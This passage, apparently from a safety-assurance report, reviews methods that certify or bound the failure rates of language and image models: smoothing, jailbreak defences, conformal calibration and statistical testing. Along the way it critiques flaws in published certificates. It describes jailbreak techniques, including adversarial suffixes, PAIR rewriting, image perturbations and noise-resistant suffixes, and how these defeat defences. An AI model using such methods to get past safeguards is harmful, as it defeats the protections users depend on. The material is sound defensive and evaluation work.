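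A prompt counted as "safe" here may still get an unacceptable answer up to 10% of the time. If the company wanted its assistant to give a harmful answer to a particular dangerous request no more than once in 3,000 tries, it would have to require a probability of about 0.9997 that the answer is acceptable, and could leave at most 0.03% of the probability unresolved. To save time, BEAVER sets aside very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. In the code task, these tokens alone accounted for 2.4% on average. A more thorough search leaves less unresolved, but each tenfold reduction in the probability of the answers it may ignore takes five to seven times as many model runs.

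BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. That method is a weak baseline because it makes no statistical inference from the sample. By the same reasoning that turned 300 clean results into a limit of 1%, 29 acceptable answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Generating them would take at most 928 model runs, about as many as BEAVER uses. BEAVER's real advantages are that its bounds are certain and that it shows which answers are responsible for the failures.

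### Lower bounds on harm

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree but look only for harmful answers. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then use the difference to steer the search towards branches likely to turn harmful. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on the probability of harm. This bound is valid even if the steering works badly, though it will be low.

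In one experiment, Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, was asked which software packages to use to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Random sampling found no harmful answers and showed only, with 95% confidence, that their probability was below 9.2%. In its most successful run, the steered search used the same budget of about 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability was at least 4 in 100 million.

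Such a bound can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain any amount of harm. To prove a model unsafe, the lower bound must exceed the tolerable failure rate. A bound of four in 100 million would not refute a claim that allowed one harmful answer in 3,000, a rate thousands of times higher. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their examples that the model "cannot be certified for safety", which is true only if the safety claim is that harm never happens or is extremely rare.

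Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on two models, with 50 prompts from each of two tasks. Of the 200 combinations of model and prompt, BEAVER certified 92 as risky and 43 as safe. Their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method certified 51 as risky and none as safe, because that method cannot certify safety. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER, because it tested whether the probability of harm exceeds 10%, while Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for very rare harm.

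### What these proofs leave out

Both methods assume the judge's decisions are correct. In the Wi-Fi experiment, the judge was a list of three words, one of them the name of a general-purpose networking package, so it would count any harmless answer that mentioned the package as harmful.

The bounds also depend on the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token. BEAVER's main results are for temperature 1, where the model uses its original probabilities. Many products use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. When Wadhwa and colleagues made Qwen3-4B always choose the most likely token, the number of safe prompts in the code task rose from 53 to 215 and no prompts remained open. The company should verify the model with the settings it will use, and repeat the verification if it changes them. Even with identical settings, 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts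 changed from one run to the next because the computed probabilities varied slightly.

Length is a more serious obstacle. Thirty-two tokens is one or two sentences, but a harmful set of instructions could run to several pages, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues handled this by sampling a chain and bounding the answers that could follow it. For one model, 7 of 10 prompts in the toxicity task were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a proof for one chain provides little assurance about the prompt as a whole.

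Finally, each guarantee covers only one exact prompt, including any hidden instructions and earlier messages. Wadhwa and colleagues address this by certifying a random sample of prompts from a large collection. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 27% of the prompts in their code collection are risky. They count open prompts as not risky, which is the cautious choice when trying to prove danger. A developer trying to prove safety would have to count them as failures, and only 14% of the verdicts in the code task would then support the developer's case.

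## Randomized smoothing: certificates that hold with high probability

Formal verification is difficult for large networks because it must account for every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can reverse a single answer, but it can shift the overall vote by only a limited amount. This limit gives a certified radius, the distance within which changes to the input won't alter the most common answer. The certificate holds only with high probability because the developer estimates the vote from a sample.

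### From votes to a radius

Let *f* be an image classifier and *x* an image. The developer makes a noisy copy of *x* by adding to each colour value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to assign to such a copy.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change *g* can withstand. Suppose *f* calls a noisy copy "dog" with probability *p*, which is above one half. An attacker then moves the image by a distance *d*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 distance). The noisy copies of the new image overlap with those of the old one, so *f* must still call many of them "dog". The attacker gains the most if all of *f*'s other answers lie behind a flat boundary, directly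 in the path of the change. In that worst case, the probability of "dog" falls from *p* to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Dog" keeps its majority while this probability is above one half, which is true as long as *d* is less than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, for example, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about how *f* works. Nobody can derive a larger radius from *p* alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond *R*.

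For a neural network, nobody can calculate *p* exactly either, so the developer replaces it with a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then count the votes for that class among 100,000 fresh copies. They use fresh copies because counting the first 100 again would favour the guess. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

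Suppose σ is 0.5, the allowed error is 0.001 and all 100,000 copies get the same answer. If *p* were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, a unanimous vote would have a probability of less than 0.001. The developer can therefore take 0.99993 as the lower bound on *p*. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. If 99% of the copies agree, the radius falls to about 1.1, and if 80% agree, it falls to about 0.4.

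Even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above 1.9 with these settings, and using ten times as many copies would raise this ceiling only to about 2.2. Reviewers can use the ceiling to check published figures. For example, one row of Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists certificates at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. That is impossible with 100,000 copies, so the listed noise level is probably a misprint.

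Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. The largest of Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz models, built seven years later, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. However, its certificates are certain and take one run of the network each, while Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image. The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers without any attack also fell as the noise increased, from 67% for the one used at a radius of 0.5 to 44% for the one used at a radius of 3.

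The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier *g*, not the original network *f*. A company that certifies *g* but deploys *f* to save time has no certificate for the system its customers use.

### How much change a radius allows

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.5 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That movement is about a third of one grey level on the usual 255-step scale. An attacker limited to whole steps could change about 11% of the values by one step each.

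The attacker can also concentrate the change. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change ten pixels by 80 steps each or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The certified changes are much smaller than the noise used to produce the certificate. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves each value by more than a hundred steps.

### False certificates

The error probability of 0.001 applies to each input separately. The assistant in the running example receives a million requests every day. A company that certified all of them could issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average, and it would have no way to tell which they were.

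A false certificate means that some change within the stated radius would alter the answer of *g*. The answer may still be correct, and the system need not have been attacked. The true number of false certificates should be below 1,000, because most classifiers are more robust than the worst case in the proof.

Reducing the error probability shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the error from 0.001 to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82, and the expected number of false certificates falls from at most 1,000 to at most one. A developer with heavy traffic therefore has little reason to keep the usual 0.001.

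### Models that take images and text

Smoothing needs a fixed set of classes to vote on, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a judge sort the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". The paper applies this method to vision-language models, which take an image and a written request.

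Earlier research had shown that people can jailbreak these models, getting them to answer requests they would normally refuse, by making small changes to the image. The image need not be related to the request. Seferis and colleagues keep the text fixed, add noise to the image and count the judge's verdicts. If "harmless" is the most common verdict, the formula for the radius applies as before.

The experiments tested LLaVA 1.6, a downloadable model, with a second language model as the judge. Using 100 noisy copies gave about half the certified radius of using 10,000. On four graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. At least one harmful request received no certificate because most of the model's answers to it were harmful.

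These certificates do not cover an attacker who changes the text, a problem that Seferis and colleagues leave open. They also apply only to the outcome of the vote. If 60% of the answers to noisy images are harmless, "harmless" wins, but a company that showed customers one of those answers at random would give a harmful one 40% of the time. To prevent this, the company would have to run the vote in its product and return an answer from the winning side.

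The judge can also make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues argue that the certificate remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose 55% of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses a fifth of these while labelling every harmless answer correctly. It labels 45% + 11% = 56% of the answers harmless. With enough copies, the procedure certifies "harmless" as the majority label, although most answers are harmful and the judge's overall error rate is only 11%. A safety case that uses this method should therefore give the judge's two error rates separately and focus on the rate at which it misses harmful answers.

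### SmoothLLM

Developers can't add a small random number to a letter, so smoothing for text has to replace or delete parts of the prompt. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defense against jailbreaks that add a suffix of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. An attacker finds the suffix with a program that tries very many combinations. Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change.

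SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and replaces randomly chosen characters in each, for example 10% of them. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

Without a defence, the suffix attack worked 98% of the time against Vicuna, an early open chatbot. SmoothLLM reduced this to 13.9% with two copies of the prompt, each with 10% of its characters replaced, and to below 1% with more than six copies. It was much less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4 by about half.

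To turn these results into a certificate, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix change and works if fewer do. They can then calculate, by counting, the chance that a random copy has at least *k* changes and the chance that enough copies do.

Image smoothing needs no such assumption. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every change within the radius, however an attacker chooses it. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only suffixes that break easily, and an attacker can look for tougher ones. Robey and colleagues tried this by optimising suffixes against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, because the search program cannot work on SmoothLLM directly. They found these suffixes no more effective than ordinary ones. This is some evidence for the defence, but it comes from the defence's own designers and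 covers a single kind of attack, so jailbreak defences also need outside audits.

The noise also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters replaced, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this variant is about as robust as the original method, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it. If the noise breaks an attack, the vote finds no jailbreak, and the model answers the unaltered prompt, which still contains the attack. A company that wanted to use the variant should test it from scratch.

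### Erase-and-Check

Another approach assumes the attacker hides a harmful request by adding text to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, which removes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags the full text or any shortened version.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens to a request for bomb-making instructions. Erase-and-Check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a safety filter on each version. One of these versions is the original request. If the filter blocks that request on its own, Erase-and-Check will always block it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, including ones nobody has tried. The guarantee uses no random noise and does not require the suffix to be fragile.

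The certificate depends on the original request surviving inside the prompt. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or adds 21 or more tokens. The filter also has to recognise the plain request. If it misses 1 in 100 plain requests, the certificate cannot show that it catches more than 99 in 100 disguised ones. The company in the running example needs its filter to miss no more than 1 dangerous request in 3,000, so it would first have to show that the filter meets that rate on plain requests.

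Stronger attackers make the method much more expensive. For a prompt of 100 tokens and up to 20 added ones, the number of texts to check depends on where the attacker may put the additions:

| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 10% of harmless prompts. The true figure would be lower in practice, because the shortened versions resemble each other and the mistakes would overlap. But the paper finds that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens. It lists running time as the main limitation.

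### The (*k*, ε) certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption behind SmoothLLM on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found that the attacks' success rate declines gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping suddenly to zero, and that some attacks still work after many changes. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the suffix is (*k*, ε)-unstable. This means that once at least *k* of its characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε.

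The chance *a* that a single noisy copy defeats the attack is then at least

(1 − ε) × the probability that at least *k* characters of the suffix change.

In their case study, an organisation wants to defeat suffix attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters at random. They set *k* to 6 and ε to 0.05. On average, 10 of the 24 replacements fall in the suffix, and the probability that at least 6 do is 0.978. So *a* is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929.

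Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend 10 copies. The defence fails only if at least 6 of them produce a jailbreak. If each does so independently with probability 0.071, the chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000. By this calculation, the organisation could have used only 2 copies and still defeated the attack 99.5% of the time.

The trouble lies in where ε comes from. The definition concerns a single suffix and asks how often it survives random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take the figure from a curve of success rates averaged over many attacks. The same average can arise in very different ways:

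| How attacks behave | Average survival per copy | Failure rate with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack survives 7.1% of the time | 7.1% | 0.002% |
| 7.1% of attacks always survive and the rest never do | 7.1% | 7.1% |

In the second case, voting does not help, because an attack that survives the noise wins every vote, whether there are 10 or 1,000. The defence succeeds 92.9% of the time, below the 95% target, and its failure rate is more than 3,000 times the calculated rate.

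The truth probably lies between these extremes. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve levels off at 1.3%, however many characters change. If a fixed group of tough attacks causes this floor, the defence fails at least 1.3% of the time, about 600 times the rate the formula gives. Attackers would raise the failure rate further by dropping the suffixes that fail and sharing the ones that work.

An organisation could settle the question by running each attack many times with fresh noise and checking whether the same attacks keep succeeding. It could also run the complete defence, with all 10 copies and the vote, on a random sample of attacks and count the failures. The second test directly measures the failure rate the organisation wants to know, without needing *k* or ε.

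### A theorem that doesn't match its proof

Some published certificates contain simpler mistakes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a random selection of tokens in each copy of a prompt and takes a vote on whether to refuse. With 70% of the tokens visible, the paper reports an average certified radius of about 14 changed tokens.

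This cannot be right, because the method cannot certify even one changed token at this setting. If the attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies show the change. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of all those copies, which are a majority.

The error is that the theorem states a weaker condition than its proof derives. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning class to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ). When the attacker changes one token and 70% of tokens are visible, ρ is 0.3, so the required lead is 0.4 under the theorem and 1.4 under the proof, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1. With 30% of tokens visible, the correct condition allows a radius of at most 1, while the reported average is more than 22.

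Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence reduced the success rate of one attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This test result doesn't depend on the theorem, so a safety case could still cite it as attack testing, though it could not cite the radii. Reviewers should work through at least one small example of any certificate by hand, since one changed token was enough to expose this error.

### Conformal risk control

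Smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, but the developer must run the model thousands of times on every input. A marginal guarantee, which holds only on average across inputs, can require much less computation. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides a general way to get one.

The method applies to any system with an adjustable setting λ that makes it more cautious, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. The developer collects *n* example inputs and measures the system's average loss on them at each setting. The loss can be any measure of harm that has a maximum and does not increase as the system gets more cautious. The developer then picks the least cautious setting for which

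*n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss + maximum loss/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable expected loss. The second term treats the next, unseen input as if it had the worst possible outcome. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the rule reduces to

(failures + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 499 examples and a tolerance of 5%, the developer may accept up to 24 failures.

The expected loss on the next input is then at most α if the examples and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if customers start sending different kinds of requests after launch.

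For the assistant's filter, a tolerance of 1 in 3,000 would require at least 2,999 examples of dangerous requests, and the chosen threshold would have to block every one of them. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average over the sets of examples the company might have collected. With an unlucky set, the company could choose a threshold that lets through more than 1 in 3,000, and the rule provides no confidence level for the particular threshold chosen.

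### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) combines conformal risk control with smoothing to avoid running the full certificate on every input, since most inputs have not been attacked.

The developer runs the full certificate once on each of a few hundred clean images, which don't need labels. They then set up a proxy, a low-compute test that runs the model on one noisy copy of an image and approves the image if the model's score is above a threshold. The proxy can wrongly approve an image only if the full certificate would refuse it. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that these wrong approvals are rare.

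An attacker could alter an image to make the proxy approve it, so the threshold must also allow for this. The paper bounds the effect with the formula from smoothing. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.14 can raise an approval rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% under such an attack, the developer therefore calibrates the proxy to 2.7% on clean images.

The table gives their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 classifier at a radius of 0.14, with a tolerance of 5%.

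| Method | Images certified | Model runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 | Pointwise |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | Marginal |
| Proxy first, full certificate if it refuses | 72.4% | 829 on average | Marginal |

The proxy takes only one run. The other 50 runs determine the image's label by majority vote, so the saving is a factor of about 39, not 2,000. The full certificate covered 56.1% and the proxy 48.5%, counting only images that were also classified correctly. The combined method appears to outperform the full certificate only because it includes the 2.3% of images that passed the proxy but not the full certificate.

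The proxy's performance drops quickly at larger radii because of the allowance for attacks. At a radius of 0.5 it certified 29.0% of the images, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate, and at 0.75 it certified none. At 0.75, the developer would have to calibrate the proxy to about 0.08% on clean images, which takes at least 1,200 examples, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. Calibrating with thousands of noisy copies of each example takes more computation, but it made a radius of 0.75 possible for a larger model.

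For a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, the full certificate covered 89.3% of the articles and the proxy covered 70.7% when an attacker could insert one token. With five inserted tokens, the shares fell to 14.6% and 4.5%.

With a 5% tolerance, the proxy may approve up to 1 input in 20 even though an attack has changed its label. Because the guarantee is marginal, the rate can be higher for a rare class of images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where people can accept such errors, such as to audit large datasets or to decide which inputs should get the full certificate. The second use would suit a safety case better if the company trusted only the full certificate's approvals, but the company would then save no computation on the inputs it most wants to certify.

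### Stability and correctness

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates like these may provide more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing would certify every answer, since no change to the input affects the vote, but the classifier would be useless. A filter that labelled every request harmless would also be certified on every request, including requests for bomb recipes.

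Researchers already measure correctness separately, on test sets where the right answers are known. Cohen and colleagues' 49% counts only images that the classifier both labelled correctly and certified, and the useless filter would score zero on dangerous requests. These scores do not show that any particular answer in deployment is correct. A safety case therefore has to combine the certificate with an estimate of accuracy, and that estimate holds only for inputs like those in the test.

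Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have tampered with the input before the system certifies it. For example, an attacker can alter a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier confidently labels it a speed limit sign. The certificate then applies to the wrong label, and nothing in it reveals the attack.

The defenders have a better reply, which follows from Zargarbashi and colleagues' account of how to use a certificate. Suppose the system certifies the received image at a radius of 0.5, and the attacker moved it by less than 0.5. The original image then lies within 0.5 of the received one, so the classifier gives both the same label. The company can't tell whether anyone tampered with the image, but it knows that any tampering smaller than 0.5 didn't change the label. If the altered stop sign is misclassified and still gets a certificate at this radius, either the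 attacker moved the image by at least 0.5 or the classifier got the original wrong too.

The protection then depends on whether attackers stay within the radius, and often they have no reason to. Rotating an image slightly can move it a long way in L2 distance, though a person would barely notice. Cullen and colleagues also show how much protection is lost when an attacker uses a different measure of distance. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour image does not cover an attacker who may change every value by one grey level, because the total change has an L2 length of about 1.5.

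They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who learn from a published radius where not to look for a harmful change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A company can follow this advice and still give its certificates to a regulator or an independent reviewer.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defences. That risk depends a good deal on how a company words its claim. "Certified robust at a radius of 0.5" sounds reassuring to someone who doesn't know the units. Rewording it as "certified against changes that average a third of one grey level" makes it obvious that the system needs other protection.

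## Bounding the failure rate from a sample of tests

The most direct evidence for the company's claim is a count of failures in a random sample of requests, but the number of tests required grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this number, though some of them lose the guarantee.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose *n* independent tests produce *k* failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer is the sum of

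C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. This probability falls as *p* rises. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%, if the developer wants 95% confidence.

Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The usual textbook margin of error approximates that distribution with a normal curve, and when no tests fail it gives an upper bound of zero, even though the true failure rate could be higher.

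With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table gives the number of tests a developer needs, rounded to two significant figures.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
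| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

The company tolerates one harmful answer in 30 million requests, so it needs about 90 million clean tests on ordinary traffic. That is 90 days' worth of requests to support a claim about 30 days. If two reviewers spent a minute each on every answer, the review would take 3 million hours in total, or close to 2,000 working years.

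Testing only dangerous requests makes the work manageable. The filter is allowed to miss at most 1 in 3,000 of them, so about 9,000 tests without a miss are enough, and the reviewers need 300 hours. The company still has to argue separately that ordinary requests are harmless and that only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous.

The 9,000 tests must also be independent. If the company wrote 90 dangerous requests and reworded each one 100 times, the filter might treat all the versions of a request alike. The 9,000 tests would then provide little more evidence than 90 independent tests, and 90 tests without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3.3%.

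### One failure, and when to stop

If the filter misses one request in 9,000, the upper bound rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 1,900, and the test no longer supports the claim. The filter may still be good enough, because its observed failure rate of 1 in 9,000 is a third of the maximum the company allows. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 9,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 9,000 tests without a failure, and even a filter that misses 1 in 30,000 has only a 74% chance.

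A company that expects its filter to be good can plan to run 14,200 tests and accept up to one failure. The confidence level is still 95%, and the filter that misses 1 in 30,000 now has a 92% chance of passing.

The company has to choose between these plans before it starts. Suppose it runs 9,000 tests, sees a failure, extends to 14,200, sees another, and extends again to 18,900 and then 23,300, allowing one more failure each time. Each of these plans would be valid alone. But a filter that fails at exactly 1 in 3,000 has four chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing is about 11% instead of 5%. If the company wants the option of a second stage, it can allow a 2.5% error at each. It then needs about 11,100 clean tests at the first stage, or 16,700 tests with at most one failure at the second.

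Starting again with fresh requests after every failure is worse. After 14 attempts, a filter whose failure rate is exactly at the limit is more likely than not to have produced a clean sample. A reviewer who sees only that sample cannot tell that the test was restarted, so the safety case should list every test run, including the abandoned ones.

The company will probably want to fix the filter after a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that ruling this out seems to require running the repaired system for a long time. The count of clean tests therefore goes back to zero. The new tests also need new requests, because engineers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

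### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about aircraft computers that had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

They reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after *t* hours without a failure. Under their model, the probability of at least *s* more clean hours is

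*t*/(*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore one half. If the company saw no harmful answers from its assistant in 90 days, it could estimate the chance of another 30 clean days as 90/120, or 75%.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

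A good development process provides only limited assurance. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* of its past uses. With no other knowledge, the expected probability that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance of failure next time is one in twelve, which is far too high to support a claim about a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

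Butler and Finelli made the same case for NASA that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time for one copy would fall to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems were like this.

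Computing has since become much cheaper, which widens the exception. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but say that the weak point then becomes the test equipment and the judge that decides whether each output is correct. If reviewers miss half of a language model's harmful answers, 9,000 apparently clean tests support a failure-rate bound of 1 in 1,500, not 1 in 3,000.

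They also hold that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

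Another response is to design the system so that it needs less testing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right architecture gives an assessor a simple formula for confidence. In the best-known version, a complex main system has a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has any fault, the assessor can multiply the two to get a failure probability of one in a million for the whole system. This approach is hard to apply to the assistant, because nobody could credibly argue that a neural network that reads customers' requests might never make a mistake.

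So the 1993 argument still holds for a limit of one in a billion per hour, but it does not rule out a limit of 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Perl say that RoMA and gRoMA, the tools in their certification scheme, compute a "definitive" upper bound on the failure rate, even when the limit is one in a billion.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, wanted to measure how often small random changes to an image make a classifier fail. Such failures can be too rare to count directly, so RoMA measures how close each changed image comes to causing one:

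1. Make many randomly changed copies of an image, typically 1,000, with each change below a set size.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and test again. If the scores still aren't normal, stop without a result.
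4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the normal curve to work out how often a score would exceed a failure threshold, such as 60%.

In one of their examples, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of changed images should cross it. A wrong answer with less than 60% confidence does not count as a failure, on the grounds that the system would warn its operator.

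Levy and Katz tested a classifier on all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the images before the transformation. In the main experiment, their method, RoMA, produced a result for 90% of the images. The average failure rate was 0.6% for trucks and 2.9% for cats.

RoMA covers one image at a time. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended it to a whole category by drawing 100 images, running RoMA on each and averaging the scores. Images that the classifier already gets wrong don't enter the average, so the result leaves out ordinary mistakes. To allow for sampling error, they use Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true average by *t* or more is at most

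exp(−2*nt*²).

### Whether the bound is definitive

RoMA has to extrapolate to estimate very low failure rates. In a sample of 1,000 normally distributed scores, the highest is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean. A score with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded is six standard deviations above the mean. RoMA uses the fitted normal curve to estimate probabilities beyond the highest sampled score, but the normality test cannot check the curve where there are no scores.

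Suppose 1 in every 10,000 changes causes a confident mistake, perhaps because it imitates a feature of another category, while all the other scores are normally distributed with a mean six standard deviations from the threshold. A sample of 1,000 changes has a 90% chance of containing none of these mistakes. The scores then pass the normality test, and RoMA reports a failure rate of about one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low. The exact binomial bound from the same 1,000 clean results is 1 in 330, which is much weaker but correct, since the true rate is below it.

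Even if the scores were perfectly normal, RoMA would give an estimate of the failure rate, not an upper bound. If it estimates one in a billion from 1,000 samples, the true rate could easily be four times as high because of random error in the mean and standard deviation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified, which is hard to reconcile with the word "definitive".

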